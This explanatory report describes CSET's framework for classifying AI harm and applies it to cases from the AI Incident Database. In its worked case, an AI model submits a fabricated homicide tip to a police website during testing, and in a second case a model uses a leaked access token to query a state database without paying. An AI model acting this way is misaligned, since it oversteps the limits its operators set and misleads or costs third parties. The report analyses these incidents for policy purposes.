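# CSET's "Understanding AI Harms: An Overview" (2023) and how to classify AI harm with it

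## What the explainer is and why CSET wrote it

"Understanding AI Harms: An Overview" is an explainer for policymakers. It describes how to tell whether something counts as harm from an AI system, what part the system played, and how close a threatened harm is to happening. Heather Frase and Owen Daniels wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. The explainer is under 2,000 words long and reports no new data. CSET's archive lists it as a "blog post".

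*Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, a later CSET brief by Daniels and Murdick (2024), gives the explainer's publication date as August 11, 2023, and lists Daniels as an Andrew W. Marshall fellow in July 2024. Frase was a senior fellow in 2023 and led CSET's research on AI assessment. According to CSET's profile, Frase had previously spent 14 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, designing metrics and data collection plans for tests of major defense systems. The explainer reads a little like a tester's checklist, with four components of harm, three routes to it and four grades of exposure.

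Events in Washington in the summer of 2023 prompted the explainer. AI developers had been telling Congress how far their technology might transform society, and on July 21 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI firms, as CSET noted at the time. The explainer came out three weeks later. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for AI under an independent oversight body, and in October President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Frase and Daniels wrote for people about to make decisions like these. In their last sentence, they name their intended readers as members of Congress and officials in the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security.

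Frase and Daniels start from the premise that policymakers "first need to grasp the different types of harm" before they decide how to regulate, but they offer little argument for it. The best support comes from the 2024 brief, where Daniels and Murdick reason that AI systems differ too much in their risks and harms for a single regulatory approach to be plausible. For example, a rule written for a hiring tool that marks down certain names may not address a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian. But Daniels and Murdick also point out that existing laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, might already cover some AI harms. Where they do, an official needs the statute's categories at least as much as the explainer's.

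### The basic terms

In 2019, fraudsters used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to cheat a UK firm out of €220,000. The lost money is the *harm*. The firm is the *entity*, CSET's word for whoever or whatever suffers the harm. An entity can also be a group of people, a place, a product or the natural environment. An *incident* is the episode as recorded in a database, and this one is number 200 in the AI Incident Database. A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories for describing incidents, which lets an analyst count this fraud together with others like it.

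The word "harm" is harder to define, and CSET deliberately left its meaning somewhat open. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), the technical paper on which the explainer is based, divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Examples include a broken arm, a damaged car and lost income. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm or damage to a reputation, cannot be observed directly, even where its consequences are visible.

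CSET then defines *AI harm* as harm or potential harm to an entity, where the harm is directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. If the harm definitely occurred, CSET calls it a *harm event*. If it did not occur but reasonably could have, CSET calls it a *harm issue*. This definition is broader than most people's use of the word "harm" because it includes harm that never happened.

### The AI Incident Database

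The categories came out of work on real cases, nearly all of them from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near harms involving AI. CSET worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, to create the database. It opened to the public in November 2020 and was modeled on the aviation industry's incident databases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit set up for the purpose, runs it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists CSET as a contributor of taxonomies and Frase, who has since left CSET, as a board member.

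Anyone can submit a case, and the Collaborative's staff also look for cases, mostly in the news. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), an editor first stores the source, usually a news article, as a *report*. The editor then checks that the report describes a specific event, that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and that the harm amounts to more than ordinary friction. If the database already has an incident for the event, the editor adds the report to it, so ten articles about one crash become ten reports under one incident. Otherwise, the editor opens a new incident with its own number.

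The editors do not investigate whether the story is true. The archive holds "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", in the guide's words, which is why many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

In June 2023, when Hoffmann and Frase were finishing their paper, the database held more than 2,500 reports on over 540 incidents. It had passed 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), and the incident numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

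That growth doesn't measure how much harm AI does. Hoffmann and Frase found that over 99 percent of the reports were in English, and they warned that the archive probably favors newsworthy harms and misses many that occur before a system is in use. The totals also depend on where the editors look. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of AI-made videos around an election there had prompted a deliberate search back through the local press.

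### Why the data were hard to combine

The AI Incident Database was not the only collection in 2023. Hoffmann and Frase list three others that were already running:

- the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, or AIAAIC
- the AI Vulnerability Database, which sorts cases into problems of security, ethics and performance
- a database of AI lawsuits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was preparing a fifth collection. Small nonprofits or groups of volunteers maintained the other four, and each had its own idea of what to include.

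The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both showed incidents rising steeply, but their totals were far apart. Hoffmann and Frase say the gap is likely due to different definitions of AI harm and different ways of collecting cases, though they did not test this by matching the two collections case by case. Their explanation is plausible because what people regard as harm depends on local law and custom. For example, they note that views of libel differ so much between countries that claimants look for the most favorable place to sue.

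CSET and the AI Incident Database both use the words *incident* and *issue*, but define them differently. Suppose a robot starts swinging its arm dangerously and a worker nearby cuts the power before it hits anyone. Under the database's current guide, this is an *incident*, because incidents include near harm, while issues are harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Under CSET's definitions, it is a harm *issue*, specifically a near miss. An analyst who removed the issues from both data sets to keep only the real cases would therefore lose the robot case from CSET's data but not from the database's.

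The unit of counting varies as well. Hoffmann notes that a single incident number may cover one documented harm or a series of related harms that the press has reported as a single story. The totals have not converged since. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database that summer. The OECD includes hazards and compiles its list by automatically processing news articles, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

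CSET's Hoffmann and Frase proposed a common framework rather than a single definition for everyone. Organizations could adapt the framework as long as they recorded their changes. Two databases might still classify the same case differently, but readers could use those records to find out why.

### How the framework, the taxonomy and the explainer fit together

Three pieces of CSET's work have similar names and overlapping contents. The *harm framework* is the general scheme for classifying harm in Hoffmann and Frase's July 2023 paper. The *incident taxonomy*, whose full name is the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID, adapts that framework to the AI Incident Database. The explainer presents the framework to policymakers. Hoffmann and Frase often use "taxonomy" for any customized version of the framework, so the word doesn't always refer to the incident taxonomy.

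CSET made a first taxonomy for the database in 2021. Over about a year, its annotators, who read the reports on each incident and record standardized answers about it, worked through around 100 incidents and found problems with the definitions. CSET also consulted outside bodies, including the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It developed the harm framework from this experience. The incident taxonomy, which is the second edition of the 2021 taxonomy, is the first worked application of the framework. CSET published a detailed annotation guide separately on GitHub, and the explainer links to both the framework and the guide.

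The three differ in what they settle and what they leave to the user.

| | Harm framework | Incident taxonomy | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 36-page paper | Categories and annotation guide | Web article |
| Main users | Organizations that track AI harm | CSET's annotators and users of the database | Policymakers |
| What counts as AI | Each user decides | Machine learning and other contemporary techniques, but not rule-based or statistical algorithms | Examples only |
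| Harm that has not happened | Harm issue | Near miss or other harm issue, for tangible harm only | Probable, implied or speculative |
| Kinds of intangible harm | Five suggested, users may add more | Three | Examples only |

CSET's framework suggests privacy violations as a kind of intangible harm, but its 2023 taxonomy has no separate category for them. CSET chose to focus on three kinds of intangible harm that turned up often and that annotators could judge with reasonable confidence. Someone who searched CSET's coded data for privacy harms and found few could easily conclude, wrongly, that they are rare.

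CSET does not count every incident in the AI Incident Database as an AI harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show results for all the incidents CSET annotated and for the smaller set that meets its definition of AI harm.

The explainer also adds to the framework it summarizes. Frase and Daniels kept the framework's four components of AI harm: an AI system, an entity, a harm event or issue, and a link between the system's behavior and the harm. They then sorted cases by whether a system did harm unintentionally, did harm because somebody intended it, or was itself the target. They also expanded the framework's division between events and issues into four grades, the last of which covers harms from systems that do not exist yet. A legislator drafting rules meant to last ten years may need that grade, though an annotator working from news reports has little use for it.

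### What the explainer does not attempt

The explainer has no scale of severity. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the number of people a harm reaches to future versions of the framework, and Frase and Daniels did not fill the gap. In the incident taxonomy, scraped skin and a death both count as tangible harm to a person. Others have since tried to add severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic" in 13 categories, ten of which derive from CSET's taxonomy.

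Frase and Daniels do not rank harms either. They write, "All AI harms, occurred, probable, implied, or speculative, are significant," and recommend responding differently to harms that have happened and those that have not. But an agency that can deal with only one of two problems cannot use the explainer to choose between them. The four grades describe how real a harm is, and a speculative harm may be far graver than one that has occurred. Their example of a speculative harm is an AI system that accidentally launches nuclear weapons and kills millions.

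The explainer also contains no rules for particular laws. Frase and Daniels mention a few general remedies, such as making systems more robust or restricting their use, but they name no statute and do not discuss who should be liable or how much proof a regulator should require. They give examples of AI systems, such as chatbots, loan approval systems and the facial recognition that unlocks a phone, but do not define the term. These examples are easy to label as AI, but an official assessing an old statistical formula that treats patients unfairly would have to decide whether the formula is AI before using the explainer.

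## How to classify a harm with the explainer

To classify a case with the explainer, an official decides whether it involves an AI harm, what part the AI system played, how close the harm is, and whether there is more than one harm.

### The four components

Hoffmann and Frase count a case as AI harm only if it has all four components: the AI system, the entity, the harm event or issue, and the direct link. A case that lacks any of these may still be serious.

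Whether there is an AI *system* depends on the definition an official adopts. For decades, US hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race. A 2019 study found that the formula underestimated the risk to Black patients. CSET's annotators would exclude this case because a fixed formula is not AI under the incident taxonomy, but an agency with a broader definition would include it.

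Hoffmann and Frase require an *entity* because harm is unlikely unless someone or something experiences it. For example, a wrong answer causes no harm if nobody reads or acts on it.

A loan system causes a *harm event* if it turns down an applicant for incorrect, discriminatory or illegal reasons. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate a *harm issue* with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the intersection is empty, the failure is still a harm issue because it could injure someone another day.

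Frase and Daniels explain the *direct link* with two examples. In the first, a child picks up a phone that contains an AI assistant, dials a random number and runs up an expensive call. The cost is not an AI harm, because the assistant had nothing to do with the dialing. But if a hiring tool uses names to recommend applicants and its recommendations discriminate, the harm comes directly from the tool.

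Hoffmann and Frase link a harm to an AI system if the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. The system doesn't have to be the sole cause, and it doesn't have to malfunction. People can misuse a working system or operate it badly, and a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still hurt others.

In 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm because the train's AI functions did not lead to it. But a human driver might have stopped the train, so asking only what would have happened without the AI could give the opposite answer. Hoffmann and Frase avoid this by also requiring a clear chain of events linking the AI's functioning to the harm. An official should therefore first identify something the system did,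 such as making a recommendation or a steering decision, and trace the harm from there.

### The three routes to harm

Frase and Daniels then sort cases by the part the AI system played.

An **unintentional harm caused by an AI system** occurs when the system behaves unexpectedly or causes harm that its developers did not envision. This usually happens because the data, users or conditions differ from those the developers worked with. Some facial recognition systems, for example, are poor at identifying people with darker skin because developers trained them mostly on images of lighter-skinned people. Frase and Daniels recommend making such systems more robust, or restricting their use or outputs.

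**Intentional harm caused by an AI system** is harm that somebody wants. Designers build AI-enabled weapons to hurt a selected target, and criminals misuse other systems, as in the deepfake fraud of 2019. The category includes both lawful military strikes and fraud, so calling something an AI harm does not mean that anyone did wrong. Remedies for unintentional harm, such as making a system more reliable, may backfire here, because a more reliable deepfake tool would help the fraudster.

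**Harm caused to an AI system.** A person, software or another AI system attacks the system and may degrade its performance, extract sensitive data from it or manipulate its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. The remedy for these attacks is mostly cybersecurity.

Harm that people foresee and accept is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. An agency may know that its fraud detector will accuse some innocent people and use it anyway. The detector behaves as expected, but nobody built it to hurt anyone. The simplest solution is to call the harm unintentional if nobody aimed to cause it. That groups deliberate trade-offs with unforeseen harms, though a regulator would probably want to treat them differently. Hoffmann's 2025 paper sorts the same range of harms into six mechanisms.

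### The four exposure levels

The exposure level describes how real the harm is, and it has the most direct bearing on what to do next.

| Level | Test | Explainer's example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | The harm has definitely happened | Fatal Uber crash in 2018 | Repair the system and the safeguards around it |
| Probable | A system in use has a known weakness, and clearly defined entities are at risk now | Political deepfakes | Mitigate the risk before harm occurs |
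| Implied | Evidence suggests that harm could reasonably occur, but not that it is imminent for anyone | X-ray study of 2020 | Investigate the systems in use |
| Speculative | The system or the conditions do not exist yet, so no entity is exposed | AI that launches nuclear weapons | Prevent the harm through safeguards and agreements |

Three of the responses come from Frase and Daniels. They recommend nothing specific for implied harms, but their example makes investigation the obvious choice.

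In the Uber case, a self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognized this one too late. Investigators could trace the death to this fault, which gave the company a specific problem to fix.

The deepfake example dates from 2018, when the actor and director Jordan Peele made a fake public service announcement in which a deepfake of Barack Obama warned about deepfakes. The risk was current because the technology was already in use. Frase and Daniels add that AI-made political disinformation had since appeared in Ukraine, Turkey and other countries, so by their account a harm that was probable in 2018 had occurred by 2023. Because levels change, an official who records one should also record the date. The word "probable" is also a little misleading, because it suggests a likelihood of more than half, but Frase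 and Daniels set no numerical threshold.

For the X-ray study, researchers built their own diagnostic AI from datasets that developers commonly use to train such systems. It under-diagnosed patients from some gender, racial and socioeconomic groups because the training data underrepresented them. The researchers did not examine any system known to be in use. Deployed systems trained on similar data probably have the same flaw. Auditing just one of them could raise the classification to "probable" or "occurred," or show that the system does not have the flaw.

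The nuclear example is speculative because the United States has no AI system that controls nuclear weapons and has publicly committed to restricting such control. Frase and Daniels recommend that governments prepare for speculative harms that could be severe and irreversible, and this commitment is an example of such preparation.

Probable and implied harms are the hardest to tell apart because in both, the harm has not happened yet. They differ in whether the evidence concerns a system that people are using now. Hoffmann and Frase use "snow-blindness" as an example of a harm issue. Bad weather degrades a car's sensor data, and the AI then has trouble detecting lanes and obstacles. In 2023, drivers were already using semi-autonomous cars in all kinds of weather, while fully self-driving cars were still largely confined to testing or controlled environments. Snow-blindness was therefore a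 probable harm for semi-autonomous cars and, at most, an implied harm for fully self-driving ones.

### Several harms, and chains of harm

A single case often contains several harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, which investigative journalists uncovered in 2018, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud based on a risk prediction system. It stopped their payments and pushed thousands of households into debt. The system also disproportionately flagged immigrant families because it treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. Frase and Daniels count the debt as a tangible harm and the unequal treatment as a separate, intangible one.

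These harms also need separate remedies. If the authority had removed nationality from the model, it would have dealt with one source of unequal treatment, but the model might still have flagged innocent families. If it had repaid the money but not changed the model, immigrant families would still have been the most likely to be falsely accused.

The Dutch case is also a chain of harms, in which a false accusation led to lost benefits and then to debt. Frase and Daniels call this *cascading harm*, and they include later harms that follow only indirectly. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a direct link. Suppose a family in debt loses its home, and a parent then becomes ill. These harms might not have happened without the system, but the explainer has no rule for where to stop counting. One workable approach is to apply the four components to the earliest harm and list the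 rest as its consequences.

An AI system can also be both harmed and a cause of harm. Frase and Daniels imagine an attacker who breaks into the AI that drives a car and crashes the car into a building. The attacker harms the AI system, and the system then damages the car and the building. The record should include both harms, so that a road safety regulator can see the security flaw behind the crash and a cybersecurity agency can see the damage that followed the breach.

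### Two problems with the logic

A speculative harm fails the four-component test. In the nuclear example, no AI system controls the weapons, so there is no system behavior to link to a harm and nobody is currently exposed to harm from such a system. Under Hoffmann and Frase's definition, the example is not an AI harm. Frase and Daniels partly acknowledge this difficulty when they write that harms in the past "clearly involve all four" components, since they do not claim this for the other levels.

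On the most charitable reading, the components describe a scenario and the exposure level shows how much of it is real. The nuclear scenario has all four components: an AI system with launch control, millions of people, their deaths, and an accidental launch that causes those deaths. Listing them is useful because each is a place to intervene. For example, governments can remove the first by keeping AI away from launch control. But anyone can supply four components for even a far-fetched story, so an official needs to judge plausibility separately. Anyone counting AI harms should also leave speculative ones out of the total.

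The other problem is attacks on AI systems. Suppose a thief copies a company's model from its servers. The theft looks like harm to an AI system, but the model may not even have been running, so nothing it did caused the loss. Hoffmann and Frase's test again excludes the case. They list several ways an AI system can lead to harm, such as failure, misuse and operator error, but have no category for harm to the system itself.

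Many attacks don't raise this problem because they involve the model's behavior. A rival can copy a model by asking it many questions and training a new model on the answers. Hoffmann and Frase mention scientists who extracted training images from image generators, which could violate the privacy of the people pictured. If an attacker alters a model's parameters, the model may then harm its users.

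Simple theft of a model fits best as a harm issue. If the thief later used the model for fraud, the fraud would pass the usual test. An official could count the theft itself as an AI harm by dropping the requirement about behavior, but arson at a data center would then count too.

### A worked case: the false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to come up with example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

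According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the website contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

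Of the four components, the AI system is obvious. The link is too, since there would have been no false tip without the model's submission. The entity and the harm are less clear, and two careful people could disagree about them.

The tip arguably caused no harm. It went nowhere, and Bonifacic (2026) notes in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that it does not seem to have diverted police resources. That makes it a harm issue, with the police department as the entity at risk. Under CSET's definition, it was also a near miss only if luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Routine spam filtering would not qualify, but an employee happening to notice something odd might.

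The other classifier might call it a harm event. The department had to search its records and meet with Anthropic, which took staff time. The police also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and the news may have upset relatives or weakened public trust in the tip line. These would be intangible harms, and Hoffmann and Frase found that their annotators disagreed more often about those.

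The first classifier has the better argument about the murder investigation, because the tip never reached it. Staff did lose some time, and although the loss was small, the explainer sets no minimum size for a harm. To count distress or lost trust, a classifier would need evidence that someone experienced them.

The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and notified the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. This complaint about the company's monitoring matters for accountability, but the delay was not something the AI system did, so it should not count as a separate AI harm.

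The route to harm was unintentional, because nobody at Anthropic wanted a false tip and nobody outside had misused the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view of these cases may change with further analysis.

In Frase and Daniels's examples of intentional harm, the intention always belongs to a person, such as a weapon's designer or a criminal. If a model deceived the police in pursuit of a goal that nobody had given it, the harm would still be unintentional under the explainer's terms, and that label would leave out the most worrying fact, that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Anyone classifying harms in 2026 should therefore separately record any evidence about what the model was trying to do.

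**Exposure level.** If the staff time counts as harm, the level is "occurred". For harm to an investigation, the level in July was "probable". The model was still being tested, but the explainer's definition covers any system used where its behavior could affect an entity, and this test ran on the live internet. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), so the same kind of test can no longer produce the same result.

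The harm is at least implied for other companies' AI agents that can fill in web forms. Much like the X-ray study, the Philadelphia tip is evidence about one system, and it gives people reason to check similar ones.

**Multiple and cascading harms.** The tip never reached a detective because it was labeled as spam. If it had, it could have wasted hours of work or led the police to question an innocent person.

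**Response.** Anthropic has mostly responded with repair and mitigation. Besides cutting web access, it is modifying its training and has built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. Other developers could investigate whether their own agents submit forms they shouldn't.

The false tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". Another is easier to classify. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. The entity is the agency, the harm is the unpaid fee, and the link is the model's query. The main doubt is whether the agency lost anything, since the researcher might not have paid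 for the data otherwise.

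## How CSET coded real incidents, and where coders disagreed

CSET's annotators had to answer the same questions about hundreds of incidents consistently enough for analysts to count and compare the answers, whereas an official using the explainer needs to classify one case correctly.

### The 2021 taxonomy

CSET used its 2021 taxonomy to code 100 incidents and gave each a single severity rating. The definitions below are shortened from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

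| Severity | Definition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on people's interests or liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
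| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | Not listed |
| Unclear | | 16 |

The counts add up to 99. The page appears to list only the five most common answers, so the remaining incident may have been critical.

The definitions from "minor" upward also covered harm that nearly happened, so a car that almost killed someone could get the same rating as a car that did. Annotators used a separate field to record whether harm had occurred. They marked 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as near misses, and the other 44 as "unclear". They may have chosen "unclear" so often because the field seems to have had no option for a flaw that had not yet come close to hurting anyone. CSET's later category of "harm issue" covers such cases.

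The ratings also don't quite match the definitions. Annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, and a death should make an incident at least "severe". But they rated only six incidents "severe" and at most one "critical", so they rated at least one fatal incident lower or marked it "unclear".

### How an annotator codes an incident

The incident taxonomy, CSET's second edition, has no severity rating. Annotators instead work through a series of questions, which appear on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. They start with eight about the setting:

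- whether the system could affect physical objects
- whether the incident occurred in the entertainment industry
- whether the reports concern a study of data and not the AI itself
- whether users already had the system
- whether the incident happened during a test (four questions, which separate developers' tests from users' tests and controlled conditions from operational ones)

The answers help an annotator judge whether to expect harm in that setting. For example, a system that moves physical objects is more likely to injure someone, and a car on a closed test track endangers fewer people than one on a public road.

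The annotator then looks for tangible harm:

1. Did tangible harm occur, nearly occur or become possible? The annotator ignores the role of AI at this point.
2. Did the incident involve an AI system?
3. Is there a clear and direct link between the technology's behavior and the harm?
4. Did the harm affect a specific entity that someone could, in principle, identify?
5. Given these answers, was this an AI harm event, a near miss, another harm issue or none of them?

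These are the four components from the explainer, split into separate decisions. An annotator who isn't sure whether a system is AI or an ordinary set of rules can answer "maybe". For the fourth question, someone must be able to find out who the victim was, but the annotator does not need to know. For example, hospital patients whom a faulty AI tool misdiagnosed would qualify.

Annotators also record the number of deaths and injuries. A lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury.

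A parallel set of questions deals with intangible harm. Annotators look for three kinds:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech
- different treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race or disability
- violations of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms

Coders repeat the questions about the AI system and the link, but the entity only has to be a group they can describe, which can be as broad as "Twitter users". Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's AdSense, which showed ads for criminal background checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. It would be hard to list everyone affected, but race describes the group well enough.

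The two results are independent, so a single incident can count as both tangible and intangible harm.

### Why CSET separates tangible from intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more often about tangible harm. They found that death was the easiest harm for their annotators to identify consistently. Intangible harm is harder to verify. If a child watches a violent video on YouTube and cries, an observer could see the video and the tears, but not the psychological harm, which might occur even if the child never cried. Separating the two lets an analyst count the more reliable cases separately, though that count would leave out the AdSense case.

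One kind of harm can lead to the other. If the child later needed medical treatment, the family's bill would be a tangible harm that resulted from an intangible one.

For tangible harm, annotators distinguish events from issues. For intangible harm, they record only whether there was "harm or risk of harm". Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line between actual and potential harm is less clear when nobody can observe the harm, and that the reports in the database often lack the detail needed to draw it. Anyone using the data therefore cannot assume that a recorded intangible harm actually happened. Annotators apply a stricter rule to discrimination, which they may mark only if there is clear evidence of it, not because they would expect that kind of system to discriminate.

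### The boundary cases

Hoffmann and Frase use several cases to show what does and doesn't count as AI harm. The table shows how an annotator would code each one. Hoffmann and Frase leave the football camera case open, so its result is an inference from the taxonomy's categories.

| Case | Harm | AI system? | Direct link? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian | Injury | Yes | Yes | Harm event |
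| The pedestrian jumps clear | Imminent injury | Yes | Yes | Near miss |
| The intersection is empty | Possible future injury | Yes | Yes | Harm issue |
| Delhi metro train hits a wall | Crash | Yes | No | Not AI harm |
| Kidney formula underestimates Black patients' risk | Worse care | No | Yes | Not AI harm |
| Football camera follows a referee's head | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Probably not AI harm |

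The middle version of the red-light case resembles a real incident from 2016, when an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car. CSET counts an event as a near miss only if luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. The AI Incident Database's editors, Atherton and McGregor, make a similar distinction in their current guide. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts itself down, they usually don't count it as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

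The empty intersection case is harder to classify than it looks because tangible harm requires an identifiable entity, and there was no pedestrian to identify. An annotator could name the car, its passengers, or the next person to cross as the entity. Hoffmann and Frase call the case a harm issue without settling who or what the entity is.

A single "no" is enough to exclude a case, as with the Delhi crash (no direct link) and the kidney formula (no AI system).

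In the football case, a Scottish club used an AI camera to broadcast its matches. During a game in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. People might disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or distressed the referee or the fans, but the answer hardly affects how the incident taxonomy classifies it. Nobody reported an injury or a loss, and emotional distress is not among the three kinds of intangible harm that annotators look for. Annotators using a database with a category for psychological harm could classify the incident differently.

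### What the coding found

Two annotators coded each incident independently. Others at CSET then reviewed their work and checked a random selection before publication. The table gives some results from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | All coded incidents | AI harm by CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
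| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Race as basis of differential treatment | 43 | 37 | 86% |

The definition excludes more than half of the education incidents but only two of the 16 in law enforcement. The charts don't show whether an excluded incident lacked an AI system, a harm or a clear link between the two.

An incident can belong to several sectors, so adding up the sector counts does not give the number of incidents. The race field on the annotators' form covers harms that were "potentially" uneven, so the figure of 43 is not a count of proven discrimination.

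The counts don't measure how many people AI has harmed, either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two incidents from 2024, each about one person. The 12 from 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few of them described problems across a whole service. Incident counts also rise when press attention increases or more people use AI, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

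### How many incidents CSET coded

Published totals of coded incidents differ. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted 214 incidents classified under the incident taxonomy. CSET writes on its GitHub page that it applied the taxonomy to "nearly 300" incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped.

Paeth and colleagues were still writing in August 2024, after the coding had ended, so timing doesn't explain the gap. CSET may have counted every incident its annotators worked on, including some whose results never passed review or appeared in the database. "More than 200" is correct under either count, but 214 is the better figure for anyone using the published data.

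Either way, CSET coded only a small part of what is now in the AI Incident Database. Incident numbers there had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, and CSET coded roughly 12 to 16 percent of that many incidents.

The coded incidents are also unlikely to resemble newer ones. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after rising sharply since 2022. Deliberate harm has probably become more prominent too. In the 2021 taxonomy, annotators marked only four of 100 incidents as "deliberate or expected". *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of MIT's data in which 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%) fall under "malicious actors". The gap is large, although the two categories are not the same.

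### Where the annotators disagreed

Paeth, Frase and colleagues report that CSET reduced disagreement between annotators by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and procedures. The questions about the setting also helped by directing annotators to the essential details. Some disagreement remained, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the same reports.

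Paeth and colleagues report no score for annotator agreement, so readers cannot tell how much the revisions helped. The published classifications went through review, which may hide some of the original disagreement.

Better definitions cannot solve every problem. To establish a direct link, an annotator has to judge what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, and the evidence for that may not exist. The Dutch childcare benefits case is also hard to date, because nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory parts of the system came into use and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Annotators still have to enter a date or leave the field blank.

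The database also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of incidents. Its annotators label each answer as "known" or "potential" and save the passages that support it. CSET's annotators could answer "maybe" and add notes, but labeling every answer makes it easier to tell solid findings from guesses.

### The objection from AIAAIC

AIAAIC, which runs another repository of incidents, published its own taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). In it, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies "typically cater to practitioners and government" and often overlook the wider public. They say CSET's framework approaches harm mostly from the perspective of safety.

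Their alternative has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. They find that CSET covers six of the nine types but not psychological harm, reputational harm or loss of autonomy. This is a fair criticism of CSET's standard categories, and the football case shows how these omissions can affect a result. But Hoffmann and Frase mention psychological and reputational harm as categories that users could add.

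Abercrombie and colleagues also separate actual from potential harm for every type, including intangible ones. A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. This is easier to apply than CSET's approach, because annotators only have to judge what the sources claim. But annotators may code a potential harm as actual because a journalist was too confident in reporting that it occurred.

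It is less clear whether the new taxonomy serves the public better. Its working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents to find unclear definitions, but had not yet tested the taxonomy on people outside the group. People might find its 69 specific harms more precise than CSET's categories, or just harder to use.

### How MIT added severity

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. They don't object to having several taxonomies, since one may describe causes and another harms. But when each covers a different set of incidents, an analyst cannot easily compare the results or follow a trend.

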